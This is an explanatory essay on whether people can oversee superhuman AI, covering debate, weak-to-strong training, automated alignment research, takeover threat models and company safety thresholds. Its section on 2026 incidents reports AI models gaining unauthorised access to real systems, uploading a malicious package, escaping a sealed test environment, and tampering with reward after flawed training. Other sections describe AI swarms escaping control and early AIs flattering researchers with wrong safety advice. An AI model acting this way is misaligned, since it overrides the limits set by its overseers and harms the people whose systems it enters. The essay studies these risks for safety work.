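Debate seems to help people judge contested subjects. Rahman and colleagues reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) that people judged claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after an AI debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. Relying on a single adviser is risky because false claims can persuade people as well as true ones do, as in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But in a debate, a fast AI can make more claims than its opponent has time to rebut. An honest debater who could answer only five of them would have to choose well, and the judge would have to believe that those five were typical of the rest.

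Long arguments cause a further difficulty because a dishonest debater can break a false claim into a hundred plausible steps without knowing which one is wrong. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake, which leaves the judge with no reason to prefer either side. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which one AI breaks the claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, but only if small errors in those estimates don't change the final answer much. Whether real arguments have this property is an empirical question, and a long chain of delicate reasoning might not have it.

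### Training on a weaker teacher's answers

A supervisor who can't check each answer might still be able to train an AI that gives good ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels.

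They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (result − weak) ÷ (strong − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the large model trained on the small model's labels scores 75%, the share is

(75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5

A share of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a share of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

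A student can surpass its teacher because it doesn't have to learn the task from the teacher's labels. A large model may already be able to tell whether a film review is favourable, and need the labels only to find out that the trainer wants it to do this. This works best when the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because a capable student can learn to copy a consistent mistake, such as always misreading sarcasm.

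| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, with GPT-4 learning from a model at the level of GPT-2 | About half |
| The same, when training also rewarded confident disagreement with the teacher | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles, small gap between teacher and student | Over 40% at best |
| Chess puzzles, largest gap | Close to none |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% |

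The weakest result is on the task closest to how companies train chatbots, predicting which answers people will prefer so that those answers can be rewarded. Even when the gap between teacher and student was small, the student recovered no more than about a fifth of the difference in performance. In chess, a fixed teacher became less useful as its student got larger, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a vastly superhuman AI.

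Burns and colleagues listed two reasons why their test might be easier than the real problem. A future model might be so good at predicting people that it learns to copy their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had less practice at copying the mistakes of a small model. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of human writing about the tasks in the test, but nobody has written about tasks that no human can do. The formula for the share also requires correct answers, so researchers can use it only on tasks that somebody can already check.

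In 2025 Lang, Huang and Li got better students by using debates between strong models to help the weak teacher label examples. Wen and colleagues removed the teacher in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They had a model choose the set of answers that best fitted together, then trained it on those answers. On questions about mathematics and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. But this approach finds only ideas that are already prominent in the model, so it could not discover an arbitrary preference such as liking poems that mention the sun.

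The risk concerns AI teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that a student gains most from a teacher that knows different things, and that models make more similar mistakes as they improve. Two AIs that each miss 10% of the flaws in a safety report will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same flaws.

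### Knowing the outcome but not the moves

Some people doubt that anyone can oversee a more capable system, because nobody can predict what it will do. Under *Vinge's Principle*, named after Vernor Vinge, that premise is true of any activity too complicated to do perfectly. Anyone who could predict every move Stockfish will make could play those moves and be as good as Stockfish. So a program that plays chess better than its programmers must make moves they can't predict.

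Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains why the outcome can be predictable anyway. A visitor being driven to the airport by a local friend doesn't know which turns the friend will take but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident from a different starting point. Similarly, as a game player gets better, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from knowing nothing. The argument goes against Urban's view that nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would do.

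But the passenger's prediction depends on knowing that the driver is going to the airport. If the driver has secretly decided to go to the docks, greater skill makes it more certain that they will end up there. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, applies the principle to anyone who designs or approves another agent. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched for them and so had good reason to believe it was trying to win. Companies, by contrast, train their AI systems rather than writing the systems' reasoning line by line, so they have to infer what the training produced from behaviour and internal measurements.

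Human approval of each action becomes less useful as the gap between human and AI ability grows. A person who approves a move that only a much stronger player understands is relying on their judgement of the player. They can base that judgement on past results where those are visible, as in chess. They have much less to base it on when an AI gives advice whose results won't be known for thirty years.

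### Letting AI align its successors

If people can't judge a vastly superhuman AI themselves, they might get help from one that is only slightly superhuman. Greenblatt describes a version of this plan in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. People would hand over to AIs nearly all the work of building and aligning the next systems, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks it safest to use AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. These AIs must not be secretly working against people, and they must also be good at the job, because an honest AI that is bad at strategy could hand over to a dangerous successor by mistake.

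In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that people don't need to work out today how to make the most powerful possible AI safe. It would be enough to get a "minimal superintelligence" to help safely with the next step. If it reported that it could not find a safe way to go further, people would be no worse off, since they would not have found one either.

Carlsmith's minimal superintelligence is much more capable than the AIs in Greenblatt's plan. Carlsmith defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task, and "minimal" means that it just meets that standard. The two plans overlap in practice, because Carlsmith also sees AIs closer to human level as a key source of hope. But even if we can trust slightly superhuman AI to do safety research, it doesn't follow that Carlsmith's minimal superintelligence would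 be safe to use.

The plan also depends on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with work that experiments or formal methods can test, then using the results to make it safer to automate the more conceptual work. Anthropic tried the first part in 2026, when it had AI agents look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, without making a model less capable. It scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect safety score the method closed, so raising a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap.

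The agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large as the one they developed it for, and held up in a separate test with longer conversations. This is good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research when there is a score to improve. But a 4.5-fold increase in model size is small compared with the millionfold gain in effective compute in Greenblatt's projected first year.

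Much alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AIs doing this research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. The paper calls the difficult parts "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic mistakes. For example, a company can't find out whether an AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. It has to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about what the AI would do if it had that chance. An AI trained to produce assessments that people approve of would learn people's mistakes along with their good judgement.

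In the discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith replies that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a reasonable record of evaluating results. Their record is worse in philosophy and in predicting the future. Both sides could therefore agree on most of the work and disagree about whether the rest can wait. The rest can't wait forever, because deciding that the next AI is safe enough to build means judging a system that doesn't yet exist.

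### Small steps and the first critical attempt

Supporters of handing alignment to AI sometimes compare it to proof by induction. If people can align the first AI, and each AI can align a slightly more capable one, the whole series should be aligned. Unlike the steps of a proof, though, each of these steps could fail. If each has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, ten in a row will succeed about 90% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, that falls to about 60%.

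Smaller steps mean more handovers, so they help only if they reduce the risk of each one by enough. Suppose that going directly from slightly to vastly superhuman AI has a 40% chance of failure, and that a company could take four equal steps instead:

| How risk depends on the size of the step | Risk of each of four steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the square of the size | 2.5% | About 10% |
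| In proportion to the size | 10% | About 34% |
| The same whatever the size | 40% | About 87% |

No experiment has yet shown which row is closest to the truth. A gradual plan is most attractive if oversight fails mainly because of large capability gaps, as the chess results of Burns and colleagues suggest. It is least attractive if each handover carries a similar risk of a hidden mistake that every later AI might inherit.

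Yudkowsky and Soares object that the step from AIs weak enough to study safely to the first AIs powerful enough that a failure can't be undone differs from all the others, however small it is. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that there will be many critical differences between the two kinds of AI. Researchers can learn from mistakes with the weaker AIs, but what they learn must work the first time on the stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say this argument doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses. They accept that alignment need not be perfect in principle, but think the field understands its systems too poorly to leave the right margin for error.

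One such difference is opportunity. A bank can watch a new cashier handle £100 for a year without learning what the cashier would do with £10 million and a chance to escape. Similarly, an AI may behave well because it could not succeed in taking over, and researchers can't safely test how it would behave if it could. If it misbehaved then, the likelihood of a takeover would depend on the defences it faced.

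Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is more hopeful about learning from current systems. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he assumes that future AI will largely be a scaled-up version of today's, so researchers can develop and test safety methods now. He also concludes from this assumption that a method showing no sign of working on current models probably won't work on later ones.

Barak nevertheless doubts that people can build an AI scientist, wait for it to solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. Because AI's abilities are uneven and many companies are developing it, he doesn't expect a clear gap between AI becoming an expert safety researcher and businesses using AI agents for high-stakes work. He also thinks safety will come from many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea, and that some layers take years to put in place. For example, researchers knew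 of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying computer files, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore wants companies to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety at all times.

Barak's assumption about scaled-up models is reasonable for the next few systems, and Anthropic's result on a larger model supports it a little. But Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that most lessons from weaker models carry over, because their argument requires only that one important lesson fail when failure is permanent. More successful tests on weaker models would make such a failure less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because none of those models would have had the opportunity that makes the first critical attempt different.

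## Estimating catastrophic risk at each level

An AI with the opportunity to take over might still lack the ability, and people disagree about how capable it would have to be. Some think enough AIs at about human level could take over. Others expect most of the danger to come from vastly superhuman AI. Sceptics reply that neither level makes a takeover likely without further assumptions about the AIs' goals and who could stop them.

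Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, defined AI takeover in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In a takeover, AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths, so an estimate of takeover risk is not an estimate of extinction risk.

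### Enough copies at human level

Holden Karnofsky argued in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no smarter than people could defeat all of humanity if AIs all over the world worked together against it. He set aside whether they would want to.

Karnofsky's answer depends mainly on how many copies of the AI could run. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates he used, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

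Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs would find somewhere safe from people trying to switch off their computers, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property in the allies' names. He also doubts that rivalry between AI companies would protect people, because the companies' AIs might side with each other. Warning signs might not help either. There are usually some signs of trouble before a revolution, but people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

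In this argument, "human level" describes each copy, not the group. Someone who tested one copy and found it no better than a good engineer would learn little about what the whole group could do.

The number of AIs may also take longer to build up than Karnofsky assumed. Greenblatt's projection counts only the AIs doing research at one company. By the time those copies together do the work of 53 million people, each is already far better at AI research than the best human. If that is roughly right, there may never be hundreds of millions of AIs that are each only at human level.

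### Christiano's forecast

In an interview published on 16 November, Christiano also said the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. In Toronto he had called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, with much of that risk coming after the first year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board.

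It is tempting to divide the two one-year figures to find the risk of takeover if superintelligence arrives:

10% ÷ 33% ≈ 30%

But the 33% is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that somebody does. Christiano puts the risk without a slowdown at "significantly more" than 10%. If it were 20%, dividing it by 33% would give about 60%. The division is also valid only if nothing short of a superintelligence could take over.

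Christiano uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. That is close to vastly superhuman, so his forecast only partly supports Karnofsky. But the scenario he describes does rely on the AIs' numbers and coordination. As *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises it, a swarm of AI agents inside an AI company gains control of the company, escapes and becomes billions of superhuman copies, which take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Christiano's main short-term worry, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that automated AI research will rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of AI labour.

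Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because METR found faster progress at Anthropic. These developments are good evidence that very capable AI could arrive soon, but they don't show what such an AI would try to do. Someone could therefore accept Christiano's dates and still think a takeover is much less likely than he does.

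### Danger from the next AI

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the first AIs able to transform research are themselves unlikely to take over. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), his simplified model has two stages: early transformative AI at roughly human level, then superintelligence. In this model, the early AI matters mainly because companies will rely on it to make superintelligence safe.

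In the typical disaster he describes, a company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence and gets an answer that looks good but is wrong, much as Bowkis and colleagues fear. Nobody finds the mistake, the company goes ahead, and the superintelligence takes over. The early AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. Even if a reliable test showed that the AI was honest, its answer could still be wrong.

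Wentworth says many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2–20% because they think early AI is that likely to plot against people and succeed. He considers that range sensible for that one event but thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also see the main danger in more powerful systems, since they focus on the first AIs whose failures nobody could undo.

Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of research on controlling untrustworthy AIs, replied that stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research still deserves a substantial share of safety work. An escape could also make the later stage more dangerous, for example if it pushed companies into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. Wentworth and Shlegeris agree that their real disagreement is about how likely early AIs are to plot against people and how hard that would be to prevent,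 but neither has argued that point in detail.

Wentworth's story also shows why people estimating risk should specify which event they are dating. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome, from the time when AIs are visibly in charge. In Wentworth's story, a vastly superhuman AI takes over, but people make the decisive mistake while the best AI is still at about human level. Someone told that most of the danger comes from vastly superhuman AI might conclude that precautions can wait until that AI is near, even though the mistake has to be caught much earlier.

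### AIs that could build an uncontrollable one

People discussing the term "overwhelming superintelligence" have usefully distinguished AIs that nobody could control from AIs that could build such an AI. A slightly superhuman AI might be quite easy to contain, but with enough computing power it might develop an uncontrollable successor within months or years. It is much less clear that it could do so with very limited resources.

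The two kinds of AI call for different precautions. If no monitoring or containment would work on an AI, precautions are useful only before it exists. With an AI that could build such an AI, people can still limit its access to chips, inspect the training runs it starts and prevent it from copying itself elsewhere.

Containment also has to cover the AI's work. Suppose a company employs 10,000 AI engineers, none of which can escape its data centre. If they write the code that trains the next model, a few of them could give that model goals of their own without escaping. A test of whether the engineers can escape would not detect this.

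### What else a takeover needs

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI. It uses "superhuman AI" to mean systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so most of its objections concern slightly superhuman AI.

Several of Grace's counterarguments are about goals. The usual case assumes that an AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Grace points out that a system can reliably bring something about without looking for every possible way to achieve it. A robot that follows a huge number of if-then rules might keep a house tidy without ever considering whether a larger robot army would keep it tidier. An AI may also care only about the near future, like a chess player who wants to win the current game and has no reason to spend years getting rich first. Even a long-term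 goal might not make takeover worthwhile, just as ruling the universe might help someone find romance but would take far more effort than other ways of finding it.

Other objections concern power, which humans have largely because they share discoveries and build on each other's work. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from living in a society that has accumulated the work of millions of minds. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the brilliant John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann could not outdo the whole project alone.

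An AI would also need some way to turn intelligence into control. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a useful advantage but far short of control over the world. AIs may not own property, vote or receive wages, and people have good reason not to trust them. They would also compete with people who have advanced AI tools.

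Grace's last objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that don't quite match everyone else's, and can do far more than any individual. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end humanity. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous therefore has to explain why. One difference is that a company needs employees, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. This protection weakens as AIs replace the employees.

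The Manhattan Project example is a good argument against catastrophic risk from a single slightly superhuman AI, but a poor one against risk from Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. Grace accepts that the total amount of AI thinking matters, since AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Grace also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. The objections about power therefore become much weaker as the number of copies grows, but the objections about goals apply even to vastly superhuman AI. Grace concludes that AI risk is a reasonable concern, but that there is no good case for thinking catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

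### Influence without an attack

AIs might also gain control gradually, without any one of them doing anything alarming. Companies could run huge numbers of moderately superhuman systems, each carefully controlled, and let them make more and more decisions because they are so useful. To gain control, the systems would only have to stay useful while steering events slightly in their own favour.

Suppose that a thousand companies use copies of the same AI to choose suppliers, and every copy slightly favours suppliers that also use it. Each purchase would be easy to defend. An auditor would probably find nothing at any one company, and would have to compare many to see the pattern. If AIs made 2% of a country's business decisions and that share grew by a fifth each year, they would be making more than half of them after 18 years, although no single year would look like a turning point.

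This becomes a takeover only if the AIs use those decisions for their own ends and people can no longer reverse them. Grace expects people to own the AIs and collect the profits, so an AI could succeed without gaining power. But an owner who can't judge an AI's decisions, and who would go bankrupt without them, has less control in practice than in law. The risk also depends on how well the copies coordinate, since a million copies pursuing separate goals may balance each other out. The most cautious comparison would be between the total thinking of AIs that can coordinate and that of humans who can coordinate, which is much less than all human thinking.

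### Neanderthals, chimpanzees and gnats

Warnings about sharing the planet with a smarter species often mention Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans spread into their territory, and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what people do.

Individual Neanderthals may have been about as intelligent as modern humans, who may have won because they were better at acquiring and sharing innovations. If so, the Neanderthal example supports Karnofsky's point about numbers and coordination, but it is weak evidence that a slight advantage in intelligence would be enough for an AI working alone.

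Humans and chimpanzees are a better example of a large gap in ability, but humans' greater intelligence took a long time to give them control. People with much the same brains as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they did not dominate the planet. They gained power as they accumulated knowledge and organised in larger groups. AIs could skip much of that delay because they can start with what people have written down, so the slow rise of humans is only weak reassurance.

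Both examples were also chosen because the smarter species came out on top. Grace's counterexample is that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Neither Neanderthals nor chimpanzees designed their rivals, chose what those rivals learned or supplied their food, whereas people do the equivalent for AI, at least for now. The examples show that a less capable species can lose control without the other setting out to harm it. But we can't estimate a probability from them, because nobody has a fair sample of species that built their own successors.

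### A two-stage calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on which stage carries the danger. Let h be the yearly risk of takeover while AI is slightly superhuman, T the number of years that stage lasts, and v the risk once AI becomes vastly superhuman. If the risks are independent, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T × (1 − v)

All the values below are invented. With three years at 2% a year, followed by a 30% risk, the total is

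1 − 0.98³ × 0.70 ≈ 34%

With three years at 15% a year, followed by a 10% risk, it is

1 − 0.85³ × 0.90 ≈ 45%

The totals are not very far apart, but the same precaution has quite different effects on them:

| | 2% a year, then 30% | 15% a year, then 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover during the slightly superhuman stage | 6% | 39% |
| Takeover afterwards | 28% | 6% |
| Total | 34% | 45% |
| Total if the yearly risk is halved | 32% | 29% |
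| Total if the later risk is halved | 20% | 42% |
| Total if the slightly superhuman stage lasts two years longer | 37% | 60% |
| Total if it lasts two years longer and this halves the later risk | 23% | 58% |

If most of the danger comes late, it makes sense to stay at the slightly superhuman level and use the time for safety research. With the figures in the middle column, one extra year lowers the total risk if it cuts the later risk from 30% to below about 28.6%. With the figures in the right column, an extra year would always raise the total risk, because it adds a 15% chance of takeover and even perfect research could remove only the 10% that comes later.

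Stopping permanently at the slightly superhuman level would avoid the later risk, but the yearly risk would continue. At 2% a year, it adds up to 33% over 20 years, almost as much as the original total. So a plan to stop there also needs a way to keep reducing the yearly risk.

The assumption of independence can make the early risk look too high. Suppose that there is a 30% chance that the slightly superhuman AIs want to take over, and that if they do, they have a 50% chance of succeeding each year. The risk in the first year is 15%, as before. But if their goals don't change, the risk over three years is

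0.30 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 26%

and not 39%, because 70% of the time there is nothing to succeed at. This also gives Grace's objections a place in the calculation. Better evidence that AIs don't want power would lower the 30%, while stronger defences would lower the 50%.

Real estimates of the yearly risk are hard to find. Wentworth reports a range of 2–20%, which would mean 0.7–7% a year if it applied to a three-year stage. The 2% in the example falls within those yearly figures and 15% looks high, but Wentworth's range covers only deliberate plots by early AIs, not gradual loss of control.

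People who expect early danger should put the most effort into monitoring AIs already in use, limiting how many copies can coordinate, and keeping them away from weapons and critical infrastructure. Those who expect it later should care more about checking the early AIs' safety research and about who decides when to build the next system. Protecting AI models from theft helps in both cases. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. According to Constantin, Christiano fears that if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead.

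### What the incidents of 2026 add

New facts about current AI may not bring the sides much closer. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the basic disagreements about existential risk, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, only 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. The sample is limited to one podcast's guests, but Wentworth, Christiano and Grace similarly agree that takeover would be terrible and disagree about how it could happen.

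The most relevant new facts come from cybersecurity tests. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

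A search of about 481 million transcripts found only the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all. That low count reflects how seldom the models had an opportunity more than how they behaved when they had one. When Anthropic recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time, though only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

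The incidents provide little evidence of the coordination that Karnofsky's argument requires. Each run involved one copy of Claude working alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to evade oversight. The incidents do support his view that AIs could get into computer systems where they don't belong. OpenAI's models had gone further in a separate incident, using an unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

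The evidence on Grace's objections about goals is mixed. The models pursued only the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no wider ambition. But they adapted rather than following fixed rules. When one route failed, Mythos 5 looked for others, and runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An AI can evidently do real damage while pursuing a short-term goal, even if it does not seek power over people.

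Anthropic also tested where such behaviour might come from by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It had not behaved as badly before this training. So flawed training can produce dangerous aims that nobody intended, although in this experiment the aims were still about scoring well on tasks.

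Many current AIs behave well, but it isn't clear how much that reveals about later ones. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about this in a debate published in late November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) identifies it as one of their main disagreements, along with how well people should expect to fare under AIs that far outnumber and outthink them. As with the bank cashier, good behaviour under supervision is weaker evidence about AIs that no longer need people's cooperation.

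The incidents were hard to detect, which gives Wentworth's argument some support. Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to anticipate misalignment this severe. New monitors that read a model's reasoning, which Anthropic tried out later, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it. A false claim that a server is simulated is fairly easy to check, but an early AI's mistaken claim that its successor will be safe would be much harder. Blocking dangerous actions would not help in that case, because the AI would only be handing in the research it had been asked for.

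## Writing a level into rules and plans

One way to guard against a mistaken safety claim is to decide in advance that nobody may build or use AI beyond a certain level until it passes certain checks. Such a rule needs a threshold, which is a written test of whether AI has reached that level. Altman's proposed cap on how far AI may exceed people would need one. AI companies already have thresholds for AI that does AI research, and campaigners have proposed them for superintelligence. Legislators have mostly used computing power as the measure instead.

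### The companies' thresholds for AI research

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no threshold for superintelligence in general, but they have thresholds for AI research, because an AI that greatly speeds up research could soon lead to many other dangerous abilities.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to reach its threshold. One is for its models to become good enough to "fully substitute" for all of the company's researchers and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of it. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows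 by a factor of

3 × 3 = 9

and at double the pace it grows by a factor of

9 × 9 = 81

This is a much higher bar than making each researcher twice as productive.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. AI reaches the High level when it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches the Critical level when it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist", or when a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level without adequate safeguards, and at the Critical level it requires them during development too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

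Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, also has two levels. AI reaches the lower level when the company has used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at about the same cost. Because the lower level applies only after progress has accelerated, Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches either level.

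The highest of these thresholds are all close to the SAR milestone, at which AI can do all of a company's AI research. None of the frameworks has a research threshold between that milestone and vastly superhuman AI.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse and misalignment before it releases a model that crosses one or puts it to high-risk internal use, but not before it develops the model further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current policy promises delay only in certain situations. For example, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic says it changed the policy because if careful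 companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

Each company also judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on risk assessments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's latest framework, criticises the reliance on internal judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. Three outside bodies tested the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but none tested self-improvement. The critique also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined "superhuman research-scientist", although its models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

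### How Anthropic decided it had crossed the line

Anthropic's threshold is numerical, but the company and outside experts still disagreed about when it had been reached. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

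On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Cotra concluded from METR's wider study that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

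Anthropic then wrote on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the second rests on the company's overall progress and the models it expects to build. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the first assessment and argues that such decisions come down to judgement, however much data the company gathers.

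The evidence could not have settled the question, because METR's interval for the speed-up in progress ran from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold was 2. A precise number in a rule helps only if people can measure the quantity just as precisely. Anthropic was able to decide because the rule includes the word "expect", which lets the company apply the threshold before the evidence is complete. This wording makes the rule more cautious but gives outsiders less to check.

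### Superintelligence in campaigns, bills and treaties

Campaigners usually set their threshold much higher than the companies do. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The superintelligence it describes could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

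"All humans", like Musk's forecast, could mean every individual or everyone working together. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Anthony Aguirre of the same institute sets a harder test: a superintelligence must outperform "collective human expertise". Under a ban that used this definition, a company could legally build AI that was better than every individual scientist. The Statement also doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus.

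American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a much lower threshold in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can at least match people across most domains, work autonomously for long periods, and potentially change itself in ways that escape control. Apart from the conditions on autonomy and self-modification, this is closer to AGI than to superintelligence as most researchers define it. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before companies could release them.

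A law that leaves the term undefined would be worse. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of terms by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. A court would have trouble finding an ordinary meaning for "superintelligence" now that President Trump uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

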